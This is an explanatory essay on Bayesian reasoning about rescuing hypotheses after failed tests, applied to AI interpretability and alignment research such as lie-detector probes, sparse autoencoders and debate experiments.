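For Howson and Urbach, replacing an auxiliary with a new one, a′, is reasonable if a′ is probable given the evidence, even if scientists introduced it only to save a hypothesis from a bad result. Some philosophers distrust such auxiliaries and call them ad hoc, but Howson and Urbach think this is a mistake. In a passage reproduced in Conjectures and Refutations' *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (2018), they argue that a theory proposed solely to deal with an anomaly can still be very successful.

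Strevens replies that this sounds like "a redescription of the problem". We wanted to know which rescues deserve belief, and the answer is those that leave a′ probable and lower the probability of h only slightly. Bayes' rule guarantees that h, a and a′ will have definite probabilities after the failure, but not that a′ will become more probable or that h will remain probable. Someone who already has all the probabilities can use the criterion to reach the right verdict, but it does not explain why a′ becomes more probable in one case and not in another.

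Strevens's own account starts from the partial posterior, which puts more of the blame on whichever of h and a was less probable before the failure. A rescue is "glorious" when h was much more probable than a, and "desperate" when it was much less probable. His example of a glorious rescue is Neptune, since astronomers were almost certain of Newton's theory but thought an undiscovered planet was a real possibility. The new auxiliary, a planet in that particular orbit, was itself improbable beforehand.

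Strevens's example of a desperate rescue comes from the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed in *Worlds in Collision* that giant comets had passed close to the earth and caused events like the parting of the Red Sea. These comets should have caused upheavals all over the planet, but people reported only isolated miracles. Velikovsky answered that humanity had repressed the memory. Most people thought the comets very improbable, and were much more confident that whole populations do not forget such things. Strevens adds that Velikovsky himself may have been more confident of the comets, in which case he was not necessarily irrational. Whether a rescue is glorious or desperate can therefore depend on whose probabilities are used.

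### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose a lie detector is right about 90% of the time on familiar topics. On new topics it scores between 5% and 15%, far worse than guessing. Its developers suggest that somebody swapped the "lie" and "honest" labels in the test file. Here a′ is the assumption that the labels were swapped, and h and a are as before.

In an example with invented probabilities, a believer assigns a prior of 0.9 to h, because the probe has passed several earlier tests, but only 0.6 to a, because the team prepared this test in a hurry. A sceptic assigns 0.3 to h, because she thinks most probes learn shortcuts, and 0.9 to a, because she trusts the team's procedures. Both assign to a′ a quarter of the probability they don't assign to a, since swapping labels is an easy mistake but only one of several.

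If h is true and the labels are swapped, a score in this range is practically certain. Other faults would lower a good probe's score without reversing it, so the likelihood of this score given h and any of those faults is 0. If h is false, let the likelihood be 1/4 whatever the state of the test, because a shortcut might still work on new topics, stop working or give reversed answers. Let h also be independent of the faults before the score is known.

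| Hypothesis | Believer before | Believer after | Sceptic before | Sceptic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h: the probe has found deception | 0.90 | 0.783 | 0.30 | 0.041 |
| a: the test was sound | 0.60 | 0.130 | 0.90 | 0.863 |
| a′: the labels were swapped | 0.10 | 0.804 | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| Some other fault | 0.30 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.072 |

For the believer, the probability of a falls by 0.47, all of which goes to a′, the hypothesis that the labels were swapped. The other faults would not have reversed a good probe's score, so they also lose probability to a′, another 0.235 in total. This is how Strevens explains why a new auxiliary can suddenly become very probable. The old one loses a lot of probability, and only a few of its rivals can gain it. For the sceptic, a loses very little because she blames h, and swapped labels remain unlikely.

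How much a′ gains also depends on how definitely it predicts the result. If the developers had instead blamed a bug that made the score arbitrary, they could still have reconciled h with the result, but the chance of a score between 5% and 15% would have been only about 1/10. Given h and equal priors for the two explanations, the bug would end up a tenth as probable as swapped labels.

With these likelihoods, e affects h only by refuting the conjunction of h and a, as Strevens's account requires. If shortcuts almost never reverse, and the likelihood of e when h is false is 1/20 instead of 1/4, the sceptic's final probabilities are 0.18 for h and 0.20 for a′. Comparing the priors is not enough in such cases. Dorling originally gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary a prior of 0.6. When he swapped them as a test, the auxiliary still took nearly all the blame because few of the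 theory's rivals could explain the moon's acceleration, even though Strevens's rule would have made replacing the auxiliary look desperate. Howson and Urbach's criterion allows for this because it uses all the evidence.

### Checking the new auxiliary

Karl Popper had a different rule, that a new auxiliary is acceptable only if it makes the system as a whole more testable. Conjectures and Refutations quotes his statement of this rule and says that Howson and Urbach misrepresent him. His example of a bad auxiliary is George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that moving bodies contract. They wanted to reconcile the ether, the medium supposed to carry light, with experiments that had failed to detect it, but Popper thought the contraction had no testable consequences of its own.

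Popper's preference for bold auxiliaries is compatible with Howson and Urbach's preference for probable ones if his rule is about which auxiliaries to propose and theirs is about which to believe. Swapped labels do well by Popper's rule because anyone can check for them by opening the file. If the labels are swapped, the correct score is about 90%, and the probe has passed its test on new topics. The believer's probability for h then rises to 0.97 and the sceptic's to 0.63, more than double its starting value, even though she had good reason to see the explanation as a desperate attempt to save h. If the labels are correct, h is refuted on these numbers, because no other fault could have reversed the score.

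When a′ is easy to check, its low probability is a poor reason to skip the check, though it does justify not relying on the method until the check is done.

### What "ad hoc" means

Philosophers use "ad hoc" in two ways. Strevens and Howson and Urbach use it neutrally, for any auxiliary adopted to save a hypothesis. Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, uses it only for auxiliaries that fail to reconcile the hypothesis with the evidence. One of his examples is a creationist who explains dinosaur fossils by saying that God buried them to test our faith. In Gershman's Bayesian account, "ad hoc" describes an auxiliary with a low prior and a high likelihood rather than a special kind of hypothesis, and those two numbers determine whether the auxiliary is a good one.

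Wilcox describes a rescue as a trade-off between likelihood and prior. Adding a′ to h makes the evidence more likely, but "h and a′" is less probable than h alone, unless h was already certain to be false or a′ was certain given h. In the believer's case, the likelihood of e given h alone is 0.1, the chance that the labels were swapped. Adding a′ raises the likelihood to 1 but reduces the prior from 0.9 to 0.09, so the product of the two is 0.09 either way.

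The two products are equal because P(e | h) already included the possibility of swapped labels. Naming the fault therefore does not make h any more probable than it was after the failure. An explanation of a bad result does not restore the original case for h unless there is evidence for that explanation, though developers sometimes present it as if it did. If nobody had thought of a′ beforehand, however, the team may have set P(e | h) too low. It can reasonably correct that value, provided that it also looks for explanations of e that it had overlooked in the case where h is false.

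The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Epistemic Advantage of Drawing on Well-Supported Auxiliary Hypotheses* applies similar reasoning to two competing hypotheses. If the evidence counts against one of them given the best-supported auxiliaries, switching to poorly supported auxiliaries that make the evidence fit it better usually helps it little. Suppose a new auxiliary makes the result 100 times as likely under the hypothesis but is only a hundredth as probable as the old one. The hypothesis combined with the new auxiliary is then no better off against the rival than it was with the old one.

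### Can it be rational to resist contrary evidence?

The believer in the table still gives h a probability of 0.78 after a very bad test result, without any error in reasoning. Gershman argues that much human resistance to evidence could be similarly free of error. His argument requires a strong prior for h and his consistency assumption, which allows only those alternatives to a that would have produced e.

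This last condition makes a large difference. If shortcuts *always* reversed on new topics, but still only one fault in four could make a good probe score this badly, the believer's probability for h would end at 0.47 instead of 0.78. To stay at 0.78, he would have to think every fault with any real probability would have had the same effect.

Gershman also considers the worry that defenders can go on inventing auxiliaries forever. He answers that a new auxiliary helps only if it is appreciably probable given h, and that most invented ones are not.

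He applies the argument to an experiment from 1979, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more confident in what they already believed. This can be rational, although psychologists took it as a clear case of irrationality. If readers suspect that some researchers distort their findings, a study they disagree with can strengthen that suspicion more than it weakens their original belief. Supporters and critics of an alignment method who read one favourable and one unfavourable study could likewise end up disagreeing more, and the remedy would be evidence about how the researchers ran the two studies.

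Gershman and three colleagues tested more directly whether people take their auxiliary beliefs into account when they learn from evidence. Their subjects looked for gold by choosing between two mines. In one condition, they heard that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace a mine's contents with gold. In the other, they heard that a bandit would sometimes replace the contents with rocks. Rocks are better evidence about a mine when only the tycoon interferes, because he never adds rocks. The subjects learned more from bad results in the tycoon condition than in the bandit condition, as Bayes' rule requires. But they also showed a general bias towards optimism, so what they had heard about the mines only partly explained their resistance to bad news.

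Gershman grants that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings, and he calls it unresolved whether people are rational in this way. His argument shows that refusing to give up h after a failure does not prove bias, but it gives no reason to think that any particular defender of h has a well-founded prior.

### Retreating to a weaker claim

Defenders sometimes change the hypothesis instead of the auxiliary. Suppose the lie detector fails on new topics, and its developers now say that it detects lies of the kind it was trained on. They have replaced h, "it detects lies", with a weaker claim, h′, so they no longer need to find anything wrong with the test.

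A probe that detects lies in general also detects lies of the kind it was trained on, so h′ can never be less probable than h. h′ was also much more probable than h before the failure, because the probe had already done well on that kind of lie.

For illustration, let h have a prior of 0.5 and h′ a prior of 0.95, since the training results make h′ nearly certain unless they were mismeasured. As before, the test has a 0.7 chance of being sound, independently of h and h′, and the probe fails unless h is true and the test is sound.

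| What the probe detects | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in general (h) | 0.50 | 0.231 |
| Only lies of the kind it was trained on (h′ without h) | 0.45 | 0.692 |
| Not even those | 0.05 | 0.077 |

The probability of h′ is the sum of the first two rows, which falls from 0.95 to 0.923. It remains high, but three quarters of it now comes from the case in which h is false. If the training results had been weaker and h′ had started at 0.7, it would have ended at 0.54, and h would still have ended at 0.231.

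A developer who gave h a probability of 0.5 before the test and now gives h′ 0.92 is more confident only because h′ claims less than h. Replies to the failures of sparse autoencoders need the same scrutiny, since "the method is still useful" can be true of a use that nobody was testing.

Retreating to a narrower account is not wrong in itself. In the example, the narrower account is the most probable of the three, so the developers are right to adopt it. Someone who expects only the kinds of lies in the training data could still use the probe. But people usually want a lie detector for lies that nobody has collected in advance, and h′ gives no reason to expect the probe to detect those.

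Developers can also disguise a retreat as a rescue by saying that the test "was not a fair one" for the probe. The two differ in what they give developers reason to expect from the next test. Those who blame swapped labels should expect the probe to succeed on new topics once the labels are corrected, while those who have retreated to h′ have no reason to expect it to succeed on any new topic.

The phrase "of the kind it was trained on" also needs a definition. It could refer to the topic, the style of the answers or the prompt that told the model to lie. If the developers choose among these after each failure, they can keep narrowing h′ until it covers only the training data, where it is true but useless. Popper's demand for testability also helps here. The developers could say, for example, that the probe detects lies on any topic when a prompt tells the model to lie, and misses them otherwise.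 This claim is weaker than h, but the next test could show that it is wrong.

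## Sparse autoencoders: a failure whose blame is still disputed

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, published a negative result about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs were then one of the most popular interpretability tools, and the team had put much of its effort into them. The team described what it had predicted, which controls it ran and which explanations it could not exclude. These details provide most of what the Bayesian calculations need, except the probabilities.

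### What an SAE should find

At each word of a text, a language model's activation is a list of a few thousand numbers. A single one of these numbers rarely has a clear meaning, because it responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers think that a model instead represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, and that any one piece of text involves only a few concepts. An SAE tries to recover those directions by rewriting each activation x as a weighted sum:

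x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each z measures how active the corresponding latent is. Training adjusts the SAE so that the sum comes close to x while nearly all the z's stay at zero. An SAE usually has tens of thousands of latents or more. Training doesn't specify which concepts they should represent, so researchers work out what a latent means afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

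Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't check the latents against one directly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind therefore looked for indirect evidence. They reasoned that if SAEs are a real advance, SAEs should help with some practical task today, and they chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

### The prediction and the result

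The team compared dense probes, which are linear classifiers that use the whole activation, with sparse probes, which use only one or a few SAE latents. It did not expect sparse probes to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, but predicted that they might on unfamiliar ones. A dense probe can fit accidental patterns in thousands of numbers, while a probe limited to a few real concepts has fewer chances to do so.

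The probes read activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, an open Google model tuned for conversation. The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 more of the same kinds, and then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful requests were disguised in ways that can get past a model's safeguards, and some harmless tasks contained text that looked harmful. The disguises and tasks in the final test did not appear in the training data.

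The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single latent from the original SAEs could not fit the training data. A sparse probe on about 20 latents could fit it and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kinds. But it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar prompts, which the team called "the opposite of what we predicted".

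To predict success for the sparse probes, the team needed at least these auxiliaries:

- The labels are right, and the activations at layer 20 contain the information.
- The SAEs learned from suitable text.
- The team picked the right latents for the probes.
- Harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses.
- Given good latents, a sparse probe avoids accidental patterns at least as well as a dense one.

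The team tested most thoroughly whether the SAEs had been trained on suitable text. Its original SAEs, from a public collection called Gemma Scope, were trained on general text that did not include the model's own replies in conversation. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. The two approaches worked about equally well, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probes' own harmful prompts to the training mix made no significant difference. Blaming the training text would therefore have been partly right, but the prediction still failed after the team corrected the problem. The team also tried two ways of picking latents, with similar results.

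It left the last two auxiliaries open. Harmful intent may be a loose category that depends on the labelers' values, and the model may have no concept, or small group of concepts, that matches it. The accidental patterns may also have their own latents, in which case nothing would make a sparse probe favor the real signal. In hindsight, the team was unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar prompts.

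Its other two explanations count against the SAEs themselves, which may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form or missed some altogether. The team guessed that several of the four explanations were true.

### What the controls established

The dense probe was a strong baseline, and its score of 0.999 on prompts from new sources rules out two explanations for the failure. No probe could have scored that high if many labels had been wrong or if layer 20 had contained little information about harmful intent.

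The same score is a problem for the prediction because a sparse probe could have beaten the dense one by at most 0.001, which is not a meaningful margin. The team had allowed for this by also counting an SAE as doing well if it came close to the baseline in a substantially different way. The sparse probes missed that easier target too, so the high baseline does not explain their failure.

SAEs had also helped make the baseline so strong. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison. It thinks a dense probe trained on the uncleaned data would probably have relied on them and done worse on new prompts.

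In another control, the team measured how much information the SAEs lose. They trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction, the weighted sum above, and compared it with a dense probe on the original activation. The probe on the reconstruction scored less than 0.001 lower on the training prompts, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning on chat data. This probe could use everything in the reconstruction, so neither a poor choice of latents nor a limit on their number can explain its lower score. The SAEs had discarded information that the dense probe needed to generalise.

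Fine-tuning closed half the gap for sparse probes but reduced this loss of information by only about a fifth. This suggests fine-tuning mainly rearranged the information already captured into more convenient latents and recovered little of what was missing.

### Other tests of the same SAEs

Failure on one task could reflect an unlucky choice of task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They then created conditions that they thought should favor SAEs, with few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels or unfamiliar prompts.

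For most of the comparisons, the researchers imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method did best on validation data, and checked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the final test scores. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve scores when data was scarce or classes were unequal. For wrong labels, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary dense probe, and the SAE probe did no better. On unfamiliar versions of eight tasks, SAE probes often did worse.

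One apparent success for SAE probes depended partly on weak baselines. SAE probes that read only the last word of a prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. When the researchers let the SAE probes use every word, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a good way to use every word too.

They also found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A probe built on this latent would seem to have found a concept if it were tested only in English.

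*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on steering as well as detection. Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, for example so that it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about something else. The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in a small Gemma 2 model and two in a larger one. A language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

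Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. SAEs scored 0.165, below even the difference-in-means method (0.239), which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. In the detection test, difference-in-means had an AUROC of 0.942 and SAEs had 0.695.

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of the latents, and they blamed some of the poor performance on those descriptions. Their detection results support this, since detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when they used labelled examples to choose the latent for each concept. But steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

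These failures are less independent than they look. The DeepMind study, the main experiments in Kantamneni and colleagues' study of 113 tasks, and AxBench all used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 models, so a fault in that collection could have affected all of them. Two researchers also worked on both the DeepMind and Kantamneni studies. But the Kantamneni study repeated its core results on a Llama model with a different collection of SAEs, and found no statistically significant improvement across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. A fault peculiar to Gemma Scope is therefore possible but not very likely.

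### Dividing the blame for the DeepMind result

Let h be the claim that standard SAE training recovers the concepts a model uses, each in one or a few latents. Let a be the five auxiliaries together, and let e be the finding that sparse probes did distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts.

A sympathetic reader might give h a prior of 0.7 because so many latents have clear meanings, while a sceptical reader might give it 0.3 because many others do not and nobody can check them against the truth. These figures and those in the next table are illustrations of what each reader might have thought when they knew about the controls but not yet how the sparse probes performed.

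| Auxiliary | Sympathetic | Sceptical | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels right, information present | 0.99 | 0.99 | The dense probe scored 0.999 |
| Suitable training text | 0.95 | 0.95 | The team tried several ways of training on chat data |
| Right latents picked | 0.95 | 0.95 | Two ways of picking them gave similar results |
| Sparse probes avoid accidental patterns | 0.8 | 0.8 | Plausible, but nobody had shown it |
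| Harmful intent is a simple combination of the model's concepts | 0.5 | 0.9 | See below |
| All five (a) | 0.36 | 0.64 | Product, assuming independence |

The readers disagree about only one auxiliary, the assumption that the model has something simple that corresponds to harmful intent. The sympathetic reader thinks "harmful" covers many things with little in common except that people disapprove of them. The sceptic points to the dense probe, which found a single direction that works on entirely new kinds of prompt. As the DeepMind team also remarked, that would be surprising if the assumption were false.

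Strevens's formula uses only these priors. Dorling's also uses r, which compares how likely the failure is when only h is false with how likely it is when a is false. Let r be 0.9, since an SAE with the wrong latents would nearly always do worse than a dense probe this good but might occasionally match it by luck.

Howson and Urbach would also use the details of the failure, the most informative of which is the amount of information missing from the reconstruction. Suppose a loss that large has a probability of 0.8 if h is false and 0.4 if h is true. It could happen even if h is true because no SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, and unsuitable training text would make the loss worse. The other likelihoods are the same as in Dorling's calculation.

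| | Sympathetic: h | Sympathetic: a | Sceptical: h | Sceptical: a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Strevens | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Dorling | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Howson and Urbach | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

Dorling's and Strevens's methods nearly agree because the main rival to h predicts the failure. If r had been 1/50, as it was for the moon, the sympathetic reader's probability for h would have stayed at 0.70. The reconstruction result lowers both readers' probability for h further, because the vagueness of "harmful intent" does not easily explain it. If the loss of information were equally likely whether or not h is true, the last row would be the same as Dorling's.

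Most of the disagreement between the two readers predates the failure. The sympathetic reader's odds on h were 5.4 times the sceptic's before it, and by Strevens's formula they are 9.7 times as high afterwards. The increase comes entirely from the different probabilities they assign to harmful intent being a simple combination of the model's concepts. If the sceptic lowered hers from 0.9 to 0.5, her probability for h after the failure would be 0.22 instead of 0.13. If the sympathetic reader raised his to 0.9, his probability for h would be 0.46 instead of 0.60.

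The team began to doubt the 0.8 for sparse probes after the failure. A reader who finds the argument weak on its merits, and not just because the probes failed, may lower the 0.8 to 0.5. Strevens's formula then gives h a posterior probability of 0.64 for the sympathetic reader and 0.20 for the sceptic.

Blaming the vagueness of harmful intent also protects h, but it weakens the case for using SAEs. Developers want to detect things like harmful intent and deception, and if a model has no simple concepts for them, even a perfect SAE will not provide a latent for each. Smith and colleagues said that this explanation could point to a fundamental problem with the method, and that whatever the cause, the result was evidence against SAEs as the right tool for practical work. They did not think this result alone was enough to make them change course, but together with the other negative results,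 it led them in 2025 to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They kept SAEs for jobs such as finding faults in datasets.

### Planted concepts and random latents

One way to avoid the disputed auxiliary is to test SAEs on data where the concepts are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four SAE designs, each with the correct number of latents and sparsity level.

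When every direction was equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and the other three recovered almost none. The researchers then made some directions far more common than others, as happens in real models. TopK now recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, and nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most common. All four designs still reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

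Nobody can object that the planted directions were not real concepts, so both readers can use the same likelihoods here, whatever they think about harmful intent. Suppose, for illustration, that such poor recovery has a probability of 0.3 if h is true, because artificial data may be harder than real data, and 0.8 if h is false. The result then multiplies the odds on h by 3/8. From the starting values in the Howson and Urbach row, the sympathetic reader's probability for h falls from 0.44 to 0.23 and the sceptic's from 0.08 to 0.03. If artificial data revealed nothing about real models, neither probability would change.

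The failure is clearer for particular designs than for SAEs in general. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, one of the three designs that did badly. TopK succeeded when the directions were equally common, which shows that an SAE can sometimes find the directions it should. But TopK missed more than half of them in the more realistic version, so it is especially important that anyone who now says TopK SAEs would have passed the DeepMind test actually run that test.

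Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose parts they had set at random. In the best-performing version, each latent's direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point. This version nearly matched fully trained SAEs on how well a language model could describe the latents (0.87 against 0.90) and on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72). On a test of editing facts in the model, it scored 0.73 against 0.72.

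Staying "close" to the starting direction only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, so a latent could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its start. Random directions in a space this large have similarities near 0, so these latents could still learn a good deal. Versions with completely fixed directions or fixed activation patterns did worse. Their reconstructions accounted for about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and they scored about 0.6 on editing facts.

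Even so, the comparison weakens the usual case for h. The sympathetic reader gave h a probability of 0.7 because so many latents have clear meanings, but it now seems that latents can have clear meanings without being the model's own concepts. If he had started at 0.5, the DeepMind failure would have lowered his probability to 0.39 by Strevens's formula and to 0.25 with the details included. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

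### Did AxBench steer with the wrong latents?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied to AxBench by blaming the choice of latents. They distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the text a model reads from latents that make the model write about it. They found that the same latent is rarely good at both. Researchers usually choose a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, which selects the first kind.

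They measure a latent's effect with an "output score". They first work out which words the latent's direction should promote, then turn the latent up strongly while the model reads a neutral phrase and check whether those words become more likely. The next table compares the results on the larger Gemma model. In the table, LoRA is a method of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of added weights.

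| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without the filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with output scores of at least 0.1, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

This is a fairly good rescue of the claim that SAEs can steer. The new auxiliary hypothesis yielded a prediction that could have failed, and filtering did raise the scores. The hypothesis also explains an odd result in AxBench, where choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering.

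However, the filter explains only part of the improvement. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their filtered scores with AxBench's. Filtering raised their own scores by 86% at layer 20 and only 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total gain was present before filtering, so it must come from some other difference between their set-up and AxBench's.

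Later work supports the general diagnosis but not this exact filter. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents with the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept at most the 50 best matches for each site and layer. On several sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. When they used 100 random latents with their original descriptions, the score was about as low as AxBench's. The output score made only a modest difference in their experiments. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer.

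Keeping only the best matches changes the question a little. AxBench started with a concept and tested whether an SAE could steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen started with the latents and kept those with a good label, so their result shows that some latents steer well. A developer who needs to steer towards a particular concept may still find no good latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen's simpler labels also raised the scores for prompting, so part of the improvement probably came from easier concepts.

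The rescue does not extend to the DeepMind result, because a probe for harmful intent needs latents that respond to what the model reads, and the usual methods already favour those. The rescue also counts slightly against h as stated above. Arad and colleagues found that it is unusual for the same latent both to respond to a concept, such as baseball, and to make the model write about it. One might expect the same latent to do both if the model had a single concept of baseball.

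### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results all concern concepts specified in advance, such as harmful intent or the Golden Gate Bridge. They do not look for a fault in the tests, but think SAEs are most useful when the relevant concept is unknown.

One of their examples uses news headlines and the number of readers each attracted. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts, the researcher picks out those that predict popularity, and a language model describes them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, including asking a language model directly, and people rated them as more helpful. In another example, researchers used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. They found that at the end of the first line the model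 was already representing "rabbit", the word that would end the second line.

This is a retreat to a much weaker claim than the one the DeepMind team tested, which was that latents capture a model's concepts well enough to detect them reliably. The "living room" latent that failed in French is a bad detector, but a researcher could still get the idea from it that living rooms matter, then label the texts directly and stop using the latent. Peng and colleagues themselves note that later checks can catch an unreliable latent when the aim is discovery, whereas unreliability directly harms detection and steering.

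They are open about the change, and the new claim has support of its own. For example, the DeepMind team discovered the question marks, which nobody had thought to look for, in the same study that went against SAEs. The claim could also turn out to be false if simpler methods suggest equally good hypotheses, and there is already some evidence that they do. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find wrong labels in one dataset and a misleading pattern of punctuation in another, then found both with an ordinary dense probe.

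Peng and colleagues give a weaker explanation for the earlier failures. They point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a probe that uses it starts at a disadvantage. The DeepMind team already knew this, but predicted that losing the *irrelevant* information would help on unfamiliar prompts. The distinction between known and unknown concepts does not explain why the SAEs lost relevant information instead.

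How useful SAEs are for AI safety depends largely on which kind of problem matters more. A tool that suggests concepts to investigate can help someone find out what undesirable behaviour a model might have. But using SAEs to detect something already known to be of interest, such as deception, requires the original claim to be true, and the successes with headlines and rhymes are little evidence for it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts, and say that SAEs may yet improve at those too.

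## Debate and unsupervised truth probes: two earlier failures judged by what followed

It is still unclear whether the sympathetic or the sceptical reader was closer to the truth about SAEs. Two other alignment methods failed tests in 2022 and 2023, and researchers have since published enough to check where the blame belonged. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The other is contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge in its activations without labelled answers.

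### Why debate should help a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two agents answer the same question and then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides who wins. A judge who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still recognise a flaw when the other agent points it out. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth, and training them to win debates should make them honest.

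Most experiments leave out the training and measure only whether judges choose the right answer more often after a debate. Here h is the hypothesis that opposing arguments help a weaker judge find the truth, for the reason Irving and his co-authors gave.

### The experiments of 2022

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a minimal version of debate with people in every role. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, writers produced one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer, each with up to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story. They saw it alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations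 and the arguments.

Judges were more accurate when they had the quotations, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needs replies. Their writers had worked independently, so none of them had pointed out flaws in another's argument. The researchers also thought the time limit was artificial, but raising it from 60 to 120 seconds in pilot tests had made almost no difference.

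Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added the missing replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. New writers attacked the original arguments, and 16 judges who had done well in a pilot had up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% with the arguments added, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. The differences were not statistically significant. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing was not an obvious explanation.

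This time they blamed the task, concluding that debate might not help with reading comprehension but could still help with highly technical questions.

### Dividing the blame in 2022

The next table gives illustrative probabilities that a reader might have assigned to the auxiliaries before either experiment.

| Auxiliary | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One round of arguments is enough | 0.5 | The theory relies on opponents refuting each other |
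| Two rounds are enough | 0.8 | One reply should expose most simple lies |
| The judges need the debaters' help | 0.7 | They cannot read the whole story in time, but they can search it |
| The arguments and judges are good enough | 0.85 | The researchers screened both and paid bonuses for success |

Let h have a prior of 0.5, since courts use something similar to debate but there was little evidence that it works on questions like these. Suppose that debate helps if h and the necessary auxiliaries are true, and otherwise makes no difference. The auxiliaries are independent, except that if one round is enough, two must be.

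If h is true, the probability of being sound is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.30 for the one-turn test and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.48 for the two-turn test. Any fault that ruins the two-turn test also ruins the one-turn test, so the probability that both fail is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. If h is false, both are certain to fail. The odds on h therefore fall from 1 to 0.70 after the one-turn test fails and to 0.52 after both fail.

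| | Before | After the one-turn test | After both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| If h is true: one round is too few | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
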